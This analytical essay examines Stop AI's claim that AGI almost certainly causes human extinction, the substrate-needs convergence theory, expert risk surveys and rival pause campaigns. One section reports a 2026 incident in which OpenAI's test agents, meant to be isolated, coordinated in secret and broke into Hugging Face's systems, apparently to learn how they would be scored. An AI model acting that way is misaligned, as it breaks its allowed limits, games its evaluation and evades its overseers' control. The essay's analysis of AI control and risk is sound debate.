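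Petillo illustrates the premise with two examples from physics, without trying to prove it. The molecules in a container of gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, however, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially and ruin any long-range forecast. If an AGI's effects on the world behaved like the three bodies, greater intelligence would not let it predict those effects.

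The world contains processes of both kinds. Control doesn't always require foresight. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it corrects errors as they arise.

The best reply is that a controller can only correct what it monitors. Petillo gives the example of jet planes. Engineers have been very good at preventing crashes but have tried much less to control how jets affect society, and some of those effects, such as military demand, have probably influenced what engineers built next. An AGI might similarly do each of its jobs well while its side effects accumulated. This is a good reason to worry, but it falls well short of showing that the side effects would have to be fatal.

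### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen's argument that AGI would cause human extinction comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist whom Ellen calls a mentor. Landry set it out in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, which *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarises for lay readers. Ellen credits Landry with all the technical argument in *The Control Problem*.

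The theory is easiest to understand by contrast with instrumental convergence, the standard argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to seek survival and resources. In that argument, the danger comes from the system's planning. For example, an AGI might try to acquire more computers because they would help it simulate the future and so achieve its other goals.

Substrate-needs convergence happens through selection among an AGI's parts. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* describes an AGI as a changing population of parts, both hardware and code. Parts wear out, so the population has to produce replacements, which takes mines, chemical plants and factories. The parts also vary, because code learns and manufacturing is never exact. Variants become more common if they happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or get them copied. This involves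 no planning, and no part has to intend it, just as no dinosaur intended to evolve feathers and fly.

The remaining step in the argument is that people and machines need different physical conditions. People need something like room temperature throughout their lives. Manufacturers make silicon wafers with heat and chemicals that would kill us, and finished hardware can run in places that are far too hot, cold or airless for us. As selection favours parts that bring about the conditions they need, the Earth gradually becomes uninhabitable. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

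Ellen compares the process to infection by toxoplasma, a parasite that spreads by making rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat them. A rat is far more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks the analogy has one flaw, which makes matters worse for us. The new variants might help the machines around them spread, so in evolutionary terms people would be the parasites. Selection would remove safeguards that held the machines back for our benefit, just as it would remove a faulty immune system that killed useful gut bacteria.

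Petillo treats the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence. Both ideas imply that AI systems will tend to expand their hardware, but Ellen and Landry add that this tendency will eventually override any goals that conflict with it. That is a much stronger claim than most people in AI safety make. Even Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that his reasons to expect disaster were not claims about what is impossible in principle. If Ellen is right, nobody will ever learn to build a safe superintelligence, and a pause for more research would only postpone the disaster.

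*The Control Problem* also shows that Ellen shares part of Torres's critique of AI safety. Ellen writes that the field's founders wanted AGI in order to reconfigure humanity and colonise the reachable galaxies, that they promoted and financed its development, and that they panicked when companies they had helped to start began to race. This is good evidence that Ellen rejects the founders' vision of the future, but the strength of the argument about hardware doesn't depend on what the founders wanted.

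Ellen defines AGI more narrowly than usual, as machinery that can operate, maintain and reproduce its own parts without any help from people. The theory therefore doesn't cover a system that could do nearly all intellectual work but relied on human miners, electricians and factory workers. To argue that such a system would lead to extinction, Ellen must also claim that companies will automate the remaining work. Ellen expects them to, because machines would be cheaper than workers in one job after another. This forecast is plausible, but an argument that depends on it can't rest on logic alone.

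Landry estimates that, once self-sufficient machinery existed, the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction throughout the ecosystem. Ellen gives several reasons to expect rapid evolution:

- The machines could reuse functions that people had already built.
- Code can spread quickly across standardised hardware.
- Factories can make new parts in days or months, while people take decades to grow up.
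- The Earth is a long way from the conditions that machines need, so they would change it a great deal.

These are good reasons to expect something much faster than the 3.7 billion years between the first life and us. But that leaves an enormous range of possible speeds, and none of these reasons supports 500 years in particular.

### Could an AGI hold evolution in check?

Several people have challenged Ellen on this in forum discussions. One commenter on the blockade post asked why failures should build up. The commenter argued that failures in semiconductor factories don't accumulate until everyone in the factory is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct errors.

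Ellen answered that factories stay fairly safe for people because they depend on people. Workers will not stay at a factory that keeps killing them, and a chip factory needs supplies from a large part of the human economy. An AGI that could do every job for itself would not face that constraint. This is a strong reply, and it makes the safety record of human industry weaker evidence than it looks. But it explains only why one safeguard would disappear. Ellen still has to show that deliberate control must fail too.

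Another objection is that the argument would equally prove that humanity will destroy itself without AI, since people can't foresee all the consequences of their actions either and also have incentives to grow at the expense of their surroundings. Petillo uses the same dependence to answer this, arguing that people need the natural world to stay alive, which constantly pulls them back towards looking after it, whereas machines would have no such need.

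A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested several ways a well-intentioned superintelligence could escape the problem. Many copies of it could check one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. It could rebuild itself out of biological material, or keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. If all else failed, it could warn people about the danger and shut itself down. The commenter noted that only one such method has to work.

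Ellen replied that error correction works for simple faults, such as a flipped bit, but not for vaguer ones, such as the combined effects of many automated factories. Worse, a system that removes the faults it can detect leaves more room for those it can't. This is a serious point, and antibiotics make room for resistant bacteria in much the same way. Comparing every copy with a fixed original would catch any change in the code, but an AGI that learns has to change its code.

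The reply about biological material is less convincing. Ellen said that a system built like living tissue would no longer be artificial, and so would not be AGI. This defends the theory through its definition of AGI, but most people want to know whether a superintelligence could coexist with them, whatever it is made of.

The commenter who raised semiconductor factories also brought up Dan Hendrycks, who shares the worry about natural selection among AI systems but thinks people can counter it, for example by designing the systems' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. If these measures gave harmless systems more resources and more copies, selection would work in our favour. The commenter thought this possibility was enough to rule out 99% confidence, and added that evolutionary arguments have misled respected scientists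 since Malthus.

A long exchange under *The Control Problem* ended closer to agreement. The commenter found it valuable to think about machines' physical needs but doubted that extinction was logically inevitable, arguing that machines could leave the Earth or live in symbiosis with us. The commenter added that India's Hindu majority has refrained from eating cows for many generations, which suggests that an intelligent species can restrain itself for a long time. Ellen rejected these arguments because AGI would not depend on people and, even if some machines left the Earth, others would stay.

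The commenter concluded that Ellen's arguments showed at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice, which would make building AGI unwise and hubristic. Ellen responded that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. This position is reasonable and much easier to defend than a claim of certainty. Selection among self-sufficient machines is a plausible danger that AI researchers should take seriously, but people would at first have a good deal of power to shape the conditions that determine the strength and direction of that selection.

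### Testing the 99% figure

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI exists and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of extinction within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after a century and passes 99% after about 458 years.

Now suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every 50 years, perhaps because people and machines get better at catching failures. The yearly risks add up to about 0.01 × 50 / ln 2 = 0.72, so the chance of extinction levels off at 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%.

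| Assumed yearly risk (illustrative) | Extinct within 100 years | Extinct within 500 years | Over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 99% | Certain |
| 1% at first, halving every 50 years | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 39% | Certain |
| One in a million, constant | 0.01% | 0.05% | Certain |

Ellen's third step, that repeated chances of failure will push the risk above 99% over a long enough period, therefore works only if the yearly risk doesn't fade too quickly. That premise has to come from the arguments about control and evolution. The risk may never fade if safeguards always leave behind the failures they can't detect, but it will if safeguards improve faster than failures evolve.

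Another problem, raised by the bottom row of the table, is that any constant risk, whether or not it comes from AI, makes extinction nearly certain over unlimited time. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid causing human extinction would add up to 99% after about 4.6 million years. "Above 99% eventually" is therefore not very informative without a date and a comparison with a world that has no AGI. Stop AI's one-sentence argument included neither, and a reader would naturally take it to be about people alive today. Landry's estimate of 500 years supplies a date, but it is much less secure than the logic that Ellen asks readers to check.

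In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a commenter suspected that the whole theory relied on infinite time. Petillo replied that the original arguments don't assume infinite time or timescales too long to matter. Ellen and Landry may intend this, but then they need evidence about rates, which a proof that something must happen eventually would not provide.

### Objections from allies and critics

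Joseph Miller of PauseAI said he respected the protesters but strongly wished that Ellen would not tie Stop AI to the 99% claim. He wrote that even the group's natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed with Stop AI but disputed its certainty. Another commenter called the press release poorly written and its argument weak, saying the argument amounted to "you can't prove it, therefore I'm right".

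A harsher critic called the core arguments "crankery" and quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's opinion that the entire scientific community would probably agree. The critic objected that Landry spoke of proof without using standard mathematics, and that readers would apparently have to master a 517-page book of metaphysics to understand it. Ellen replied that nobody had claimed a mathematical proof, that Landry and Ellen now spoke of "formal reasoning" instead, and that Christiano had misread one statement and dismissed the whole project because of it. Ellen argued that anyone who couldn't find a false premise or an invalid step should accept the conclusion.

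Both sides also appealed to reputation. Ellen pointed out that the researcher Anders Sandberg was working with Landry, and that Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, had read the book and approved of it. Rutt has also interviewed Landry about AI risk on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*). Ellen is right that people should judge the argument on its merits, but Sandberg's interest and Rutt's approval then settle as little as Christiano's dismissal does.

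However, Ellen is wrong to suggest that people should accept a conclusion just because they haven't found a mistake. Long arguments in unfamiliar notation often contain errors that take years to find. If someone gives Landry's argument a 20% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10%, their overall estimate should be about 28% (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 10%). That risk is frightening, but to reach 99% they would have to be almost sure that the argument is sound.

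Landry and Sandberg's collaboration could eventually change this. They have developed what they call a "hashiness" model, named after cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs change completely when the input changes slightly. They use it to consider how unpredictable an AGI's effects on the world would be, and how narrow the range of conditions is in which people can survive. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* invited volunteers to write a mathematical proof based on the two men's conversations, so no such proof existed when the project began. The project's organisers recognised that even a valid proof would need premises that match the physical world.

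### What AI researchers expect

Stop AI also appeals to surveys of experts. Its 2024 press release claimed that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14–30%. Ellen again corrected the group in public. The 14% came from a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group, and the 30% came from a much smaller survey with largely self-selected participants. Ellen added that the two numbers were different kinds of average, so it made no sense to present them as a range.

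The large survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked about extinction in several ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean answer of 14.4% for the risk within 100 years, so Stop AI's 14% is accurate as a mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a version with no time limit, and that their mean answer was 16.2% but their median was 5%.

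Stop AI's event page later claimed that "2,700 cited AI researchers" had put the risk at 19%. This matches neither mean, though it could be the mean for another version of the question. The group's wording is also misleading. Only about half of the researchers answered the version with the 16.2% mean, and that version asked about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. More importantly, at least half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean well above the median.

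Stop AI's choice of individual experts is selective too. The event page gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, as 50%, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%. The same list puts Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, at less than 0.01%. Of the eleven people on it, only Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, shares Stop AI's level of confidence, and Yudkowsky is next at over 95%.

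Ellen puts little weight on these survey results, whether they suggest a high or a low risk. A colleague in Stop AI argued that researchers understate the danger because they don't want to believe that their profession will end the world. Ellen countered that they might just as well overstate it, because people in the field have been promoting powerful AI as imminent since 1956. Both biases are possible, but the surveys are still useful evidence that many people who know the technology take the risk seriously and that very few of them consider extinction nearly certain.

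Newer surveys haven't closed the gap. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods described the results as still to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among attendees surveyed before an event on the subject at Harvard University. They had chosen to attend, and their question included the word "unimpeded", so the result is little evidence of what experts think.

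The most recent figures are from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance. Serious harm from AI is therefore now a mainstream expectation, but these forecasts can't be used to support Stop AI's figure because their threshold for harm is far below human extinction.

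### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer reported that members of the US Congress responded to AI's growing risks by proposing an AI "kill switch". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

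This is strong evidence that present methods of control are imperfect. It also fits Ellen's point that a controller can't correct what it doesn't notice. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that takes a week to notice this is poorly placed to assure the public that it could control much more capable AI, so the attack strengthens the case for precaution.

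The attack is much weaker evidence for the claim that extinction is nearly certain. The agents were trying to find out about their scores, which looks more like instrumental convergence than like evolution among machine parts. They ran on hardware that people had built and powered, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. Substrate-needs convergence is about machines that no longer need people to build or power their hardware. The attack also shows how one company's safeguards failed in 2026, whereas Ellen's argument requires every possible safeguard to fail in the long run. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% should have expected incidents like this one almost as much as someone who put it at 99%, so the attack gives little reason to prefer the higher figure.

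## A permanent ban or a pause: Stop AI and the other campaigns

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 99% can both want companies to stop building AGI now. They are more likely to disagree about whether anyone should ever start again. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, want a halt that could later be lifted.

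### What Stop AI would ban

In its *Proposal*, Stop AI asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy existing models and permanently ban new ones. "General-purpose" means at least as capable as GPT-4, so the ban would cover every leading chatbot. Governments would also disband any company devoted solely to such models, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. The *Proposal* is undated and its latest dated quotation is from November 2024, so the group may have changed some details since then. But Gazetteer SF reported that Stop AI's members were still calling for a full stop to AGI and superintelligence at Kaufmyn's press conference in 2026.

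Stop AI proposes that governments immediately destroy any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. OpenAI used roughly that many to train GPT-4. The group would then cut the limit to 10¹², because better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

The lower limit is ten trillion times smaller and looks like a mistake. Stop AI compares it to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's 80 trillion operations per second was a speed, while a limit on training applies to the total number of operations. Watson could have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second.

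As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per example for each of the network's adjustable numbers. Training a small network with 100,000 of these numbers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, using each picture 20 times, takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations. The limit would therefore allow a program that reads handwritten digits but very little more, although Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialised tools. The group accepts that phasing out larger systems quickly might cause infrastructure to collapse, and considers this better than extinction.

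Some of Stop AI's other demands have little to do with AGI. It wants to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to destroy what already exists. It would let the majority of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work, and would ban AI in mass surveillance. Yet the *Proposal* answers the question of whether Stop AI wants to ban all AI with "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." Banning AI-written text isn't necessary for that, so members presumably want these measures for their own sake, or hope that they will attract artists and workers.

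Stop AI wants a new US federal agency to protect the public from AI. Its staff could not profit from AI, would need expert knowledge of it, and would have to believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Stop AI thinks that people who don't believe this would fail to ban AGI permanently. It has a point, because regulators who expected a solution soon would be under constant pressure to license the next model. But if the impossibility argument contains a mistake, an agency that hires only people who accept the argument would have trouble finding it.

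Stop AI's plan for other countries is much less detailed. The group intends to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if those governments refuse to listen. The *Proposal* doesn't ask for a treaty. If the group is right about the danger, an American ban would not prevent human extinction if a Chinese company built AGI a few years later.

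### Ellen's plan for a wide alliance

Remmelt Ellen's strategy depends less on a single law. In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, Ellen recalls thinking at first that laws against dangerous designs were the right approach, then learning about many other methods from people already fighting AI companies. Developers need data, work, uses and hardware to make AI bigger. Each causes harm now, so each already has opponents.

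| What AI needs | Harm today, according to Ellen | Likely opponents | Long-term restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bots trained on people's data spread fake posts | Artists, writers and privacy advocates | No machine takes data from people without their consent |
| Work | Machines replace workers and do the job badly | Unions | No machine learns more than one job, and then only if the workers agree |
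| Uses | Companies put overhyped products everywhere | Safety engineers and auditors | No machine acts where people live unless local people have tested it and steer it |
| Hardware | Data centres use energy and pollute | Environmentalists | No machine processes more than the data people select for a specific use |

The restriction on work alone would rule out AGI, since a machine allowed to learn only one job can't be general. A union member could campaign for this restriction without having any opinion about extinction. Together, the four restrictions would allow only systems close to the narrow, well-defined ones that Gebru and Torres recommend.

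Manifund's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a funding proposal, applies the same idea to the courts. Its organiser would connect freelancers whose work companies had copied, engineers who had noticed missing safety tests, and environmentalists tracking emissions, and look for cases to bring. Such lawsuits have the advantage that they can rely on existing laws.

Ellen's choice of allies is similarly broad. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (2024) lists among its donation opportunities PauseAI, Stop AI, an association of concept artists and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Few people in AI safety would recommend both PauseAI and Gebru's institute. Ellen praises the institute for "giving general AI advocates hell".

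The main weakness of the plan is that each ally could win without stopping AGI. Artists might settle for payment. A company could move a data centre or run it on nuclear power, which would satisfy some environmentalists but make the AI no safer. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* adds that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, while some AI safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. People who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may also then lose interest.

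Supporters of the plan can reply that delay is useful whatever its motive. An environmental group that wants to cut emissions would be foolish not to help villagers who oppose a coal plant for spoiling their view. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* similarly argues that some people mainly concerned about extinction would happily accept the slowdown from a moratorium on data centres. The argument seems right if the opposition raises costs across the whole industry, but much weaker if it only changes where companies build.

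There is some evidence that such different groups can cooperate. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* describes opposition to OpenAI's restructuring from sceptics, doomers, technology whistleblowers and creative workers, with Stop AI among them. But opposing one transaction requires much less agreement than campaigning for a permanent ban.

Activists can also easily overestimate what an alliance could do. *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* predicted that OpenAI, which then expected to lose $5 billion in a year, would fail if "concerned communities" seriously collaborated against it. They never collaborated on that scale, so the prediction is untested. OpenAI has found the money to continue, and in September 2026 it released Astra, a model that its president said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent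 AI* (2026).

### The case for each alternative

PauseAI wants developers to temporarily stop training the most powerful general-purpose models, an idea that the publication Transformer traces to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that year. The best argument for its position is that a pause gives up very little, because people can still have the benefits of AGI later if researchers learn to make it safe and the public agrees to it. Otherwise, the pause continues.

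PauseAI also has a fairly specific answer to how a pause could be enforced. Its *Building the Pause Button* explains that the best AI chips all depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands already controls exports of these machines, which have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. PauseAI concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built".

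This shows that a few governments could cut off the supply of new chips, but that wouldn't affect the chips companies already own. To halt training on those, governments would have to know where they are, which probably means gathering them in a small number of registered data centres and inspecting them regularly. Stop AI's demand that governments track hardware deals with the same problem.

ControlAI, which started in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, tries to persuade lawmakers. Transformer calls this an "inside game" and considers its most notable achievement to be a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and members of the House of Lords. Signing the statement does not commit them to vote for a ban. Lobbying is attractive because it requires far fewer people. Stop AI hopes to mobilise 3.5% of the population, which is about 12 million people in the United States,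 whereas the House of Commons has 650 members.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban superintelligence for 20 years while governments build the institutions to manage it. Its eventual goal is powerful AI under human control.

MIRI wants an international halt. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, stated the case in the title of their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, it doesn't matter which country builds superintelligence, so every government has a selfish reason to stop. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, MIRI proposed a draft agreement in May 2026 modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

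The same article describes a protest outside OpenAI in November 2026, where about 150 people asked the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said OpenAI would gain the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would gain it if only the United States did. A treaty addresses this problem directly, so it is the best of the four approaches to foreign competition. It is also the hardest to obtain, and Yudkowsky's support for enforcing one with military strikes puts off people who would otherwise agree with him.

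| | Stop AI | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | No AGI, and no model as capable as GPT-4 | No training of the most powerful general systems | No superintelligence | No superintelligence in any country |
| Duration | Permanent | Until it is safe and under democratic control | 20 years at first | Until somebody knows how to control it |
| Enforcement | A US agency, hardware tracking and destruction of models | Control of the chip supply | National laws and international institutions | A treaty like the one on nuclear weapons |
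| Methods | Civil disobedience and ordinary protest | Lawful protest and lobbying | Lobbying and advertising | Research, books and draft agreements |
| AI that is one day proved safe | Probably still opposed | Acceptable | Acceptable under human control | Welcome |

### Would a safe AGI be welcome?

Stop AI's entry in the last row is uncertain because the group gives two reasons for a permanent ban. It argues that building AGI makes no sense without proof that it will stay safe forever. This suggests a proof would change the group's mind, though the group thinks no such proof is possible. It also argues that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence, which would be a reason to reject even a perfectly safe AGI.

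The dispute is therefore over whether AGI can be made safe, and whether people should want it if it can. The case for a temporary pause depends on answering yes to both. A pause until AGI is safe will never end if Ellen is right that safety is impossible. And if human thought should stay ahead of AI even if AGI can be made safe, safety research would not justify building it.

A pause seems a better policy than a permanent ban, because it works whether or not Ellen is right. The best objection is that a pause might end too early, since companies with billions of dollars at stake would press regulators to accept weak evidence of safety. A permanent ban gives them less to argue about. But Congress can repeal any law it passes, so even a permanent American ban would last only as long as its political support. Senator Sanders's bill combines the two, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and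 a pause on advanced AI.

The second question is about values, so research can't settle it. PauseAI says many of its members were excited about AI and found it hard to accept that it might be an existential risk. For them, a safe AGI would be good news. Kaufmyn's complaint about corporations running the world would still apply to an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted.

Public opinion offers more support for a conditional halt than for Stop AI's full programme. Stop AI cites a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The poll did not cover destroying the chatbots they already use. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a later poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe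 and controllable.

The institute published that poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the call, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

### Opposite reasons for the same ban

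Yudkowsky and Torres can both support a law against building superintelligence now, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks a badly made superintelligence would kill everyone and destroy the transhumanist future he hopes for. Torres objects to that future itself, and so thinks that even a superintelligence that worked as its designers intended could be a disaster.

They would disagree about when to lift the ban. For a longtermist who expects humanity's descendants to fill the galaxy for billions of years, a century of delay would sacrifice comparatively little of that future, but a permanent ban would sacrifice nearly all of it. An opponent of the TESCREAL ideologies might see preventing that future as the ban's main benefit. The disagreement already affects how much the two sides trust each other, but it will have no other practical effect until someone can plausibly claim to have made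 superintelligence safe, which could take a long time.

Stop AI has done little to encourage an alliance with AI safety. It disrupted the effective altruism conference, and one of its protesters shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has signed calls against superintelligence. Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult".

PauseAI also distrusts Stop AI, but because of Stop AI's methods. PauseAI US said in November 2025 that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", and emphasised its commitment to nonviolence and the law.

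PauseAI is much more willing to march with people who have other worries about AI. In London in February 2026, its global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, addressed a crowd whose concerns included labour, art, democracy and human dignity. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes him telling them, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down."

Individuals also support campaigners with different demands more easily than organisations do. Russell was not asking for the ban Kaufmyn wants, but according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*, he testified in her defence at her trial. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, spoke at her press conference. Stop AI's press coordinator described Krueger's organisation, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with the group.

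### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". NDTV, apparently describing the same letter, reported that more than 1,000 researchers at leading companies had signed a warning that AI might outpace their ability to understand or control it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

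Stop AI does not appear to have endorsed either text, which is unsurprising because a company that slows down still intends to build the technology that Stop AI wants permanently banned. Some critics also see such warnings as a way for the companies to advertise their power. Kaufmyn told reporters that growing concern among prominent people showed that her warnings were getting attention. But her message to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was to "regain your humanity", and she called it unconscionable that they knew the dangers and carried on.

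Stop the AI Race takes a position between the companies' and Stop AI's, and its demands have grown. In March 2026 it asked chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, according to Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026). By September it wanted a global treaty limiting what advanced AI can do, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and it asked San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. It also organized the November protest for a ban on superintelligence, which brings it close to MIRI's position.

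The broadest campaign was "Freeze AI Now", a national walkout on 20 October. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, although only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The campaigners wanted a freeze until regulations gave the public a say in how companies use AI, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. This is a pause that would end when a political condition was met, without anyone having to prove that AGI is safe.

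The coalition looks much like the one Ellen had in mind. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, and quotes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who think AI might kill everyone. Its 18 partners include a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. Some participants had concerns that had little to do with extinction. Genevieve Morrison, who organised a walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, talked about climate justice, jobs and students who use AI to do their homework.

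Neither Stop AI nor PauseAI is listed as a partner. Stop AI's members may have attended, and the group has an indirect connection through Evitable, but there is no sign that Stop AI helped organise the walkout or formally supported it.

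## The view that talk of extinction serves the AI companies

Protesters at the October walkout raised the risk of extinction alongside threats to jobs, art and the climate. Some fierce opponents of the AI companies think extinction doesn't belong on that list, because they believe the warnings are false and help the companies the protesters want to stop.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make this case in their book *The AI Con*. They call doomers and "boosters", who promote AI enthusiastically, two sides of the same coin. They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that AI will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. They describe the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin or even nonexistent. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeated these passages in *What To Read To Stay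 Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* for readers frightened by that September's news, and complained that policymakers were falling for Big Tech's own story.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

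Timnit Gebru has objected to talk of extinction for years. In March 2023 she, Bender and two co-authors answered the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause by arguing that people should worry about the companies' exploitative practices rather than imaginary digital minds. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and make clear when text or images come from a machine. The reading list by Bender and colleagues includes a recent WIRED interview whose headline quotes Gebru saying the doom talk is "meant to distract us".

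These critics and their allies claim that extinction warnings advertise the power of the product, draw attention and money away from present harms, and give the companies' own experts authority over regulation. Any of these claims could be true without the others. None of them would show that the warnings are wrong, since people can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

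Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The writer Richard Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a technology that could destroy us all also sounds like one that deserves a massive share of society's resources. He thinks both men believe what they say, and that it helps the industry anyway.

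His best evidence is from OpenAI's early years. Drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he says that Elon Musk and other early investors constantly talked up the threat of extinction. Such warnings probably did help raise money in 2015.

It is much harder to show that the warnings serve the companies now. They haven't hurt business, but they may have had no effect on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

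The warnings also clearly hurt the companies. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded to Anthropic's researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. It calls the warnings a "massive failure" if they are meant as marketing. They are better marketing for the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

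A warning about extinction could hurt an AI company in Congress while helping it impress customers. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect, so the claim that extinction talk sells AI is unproven for 2026, though it is plausible for OpenAI's founding.

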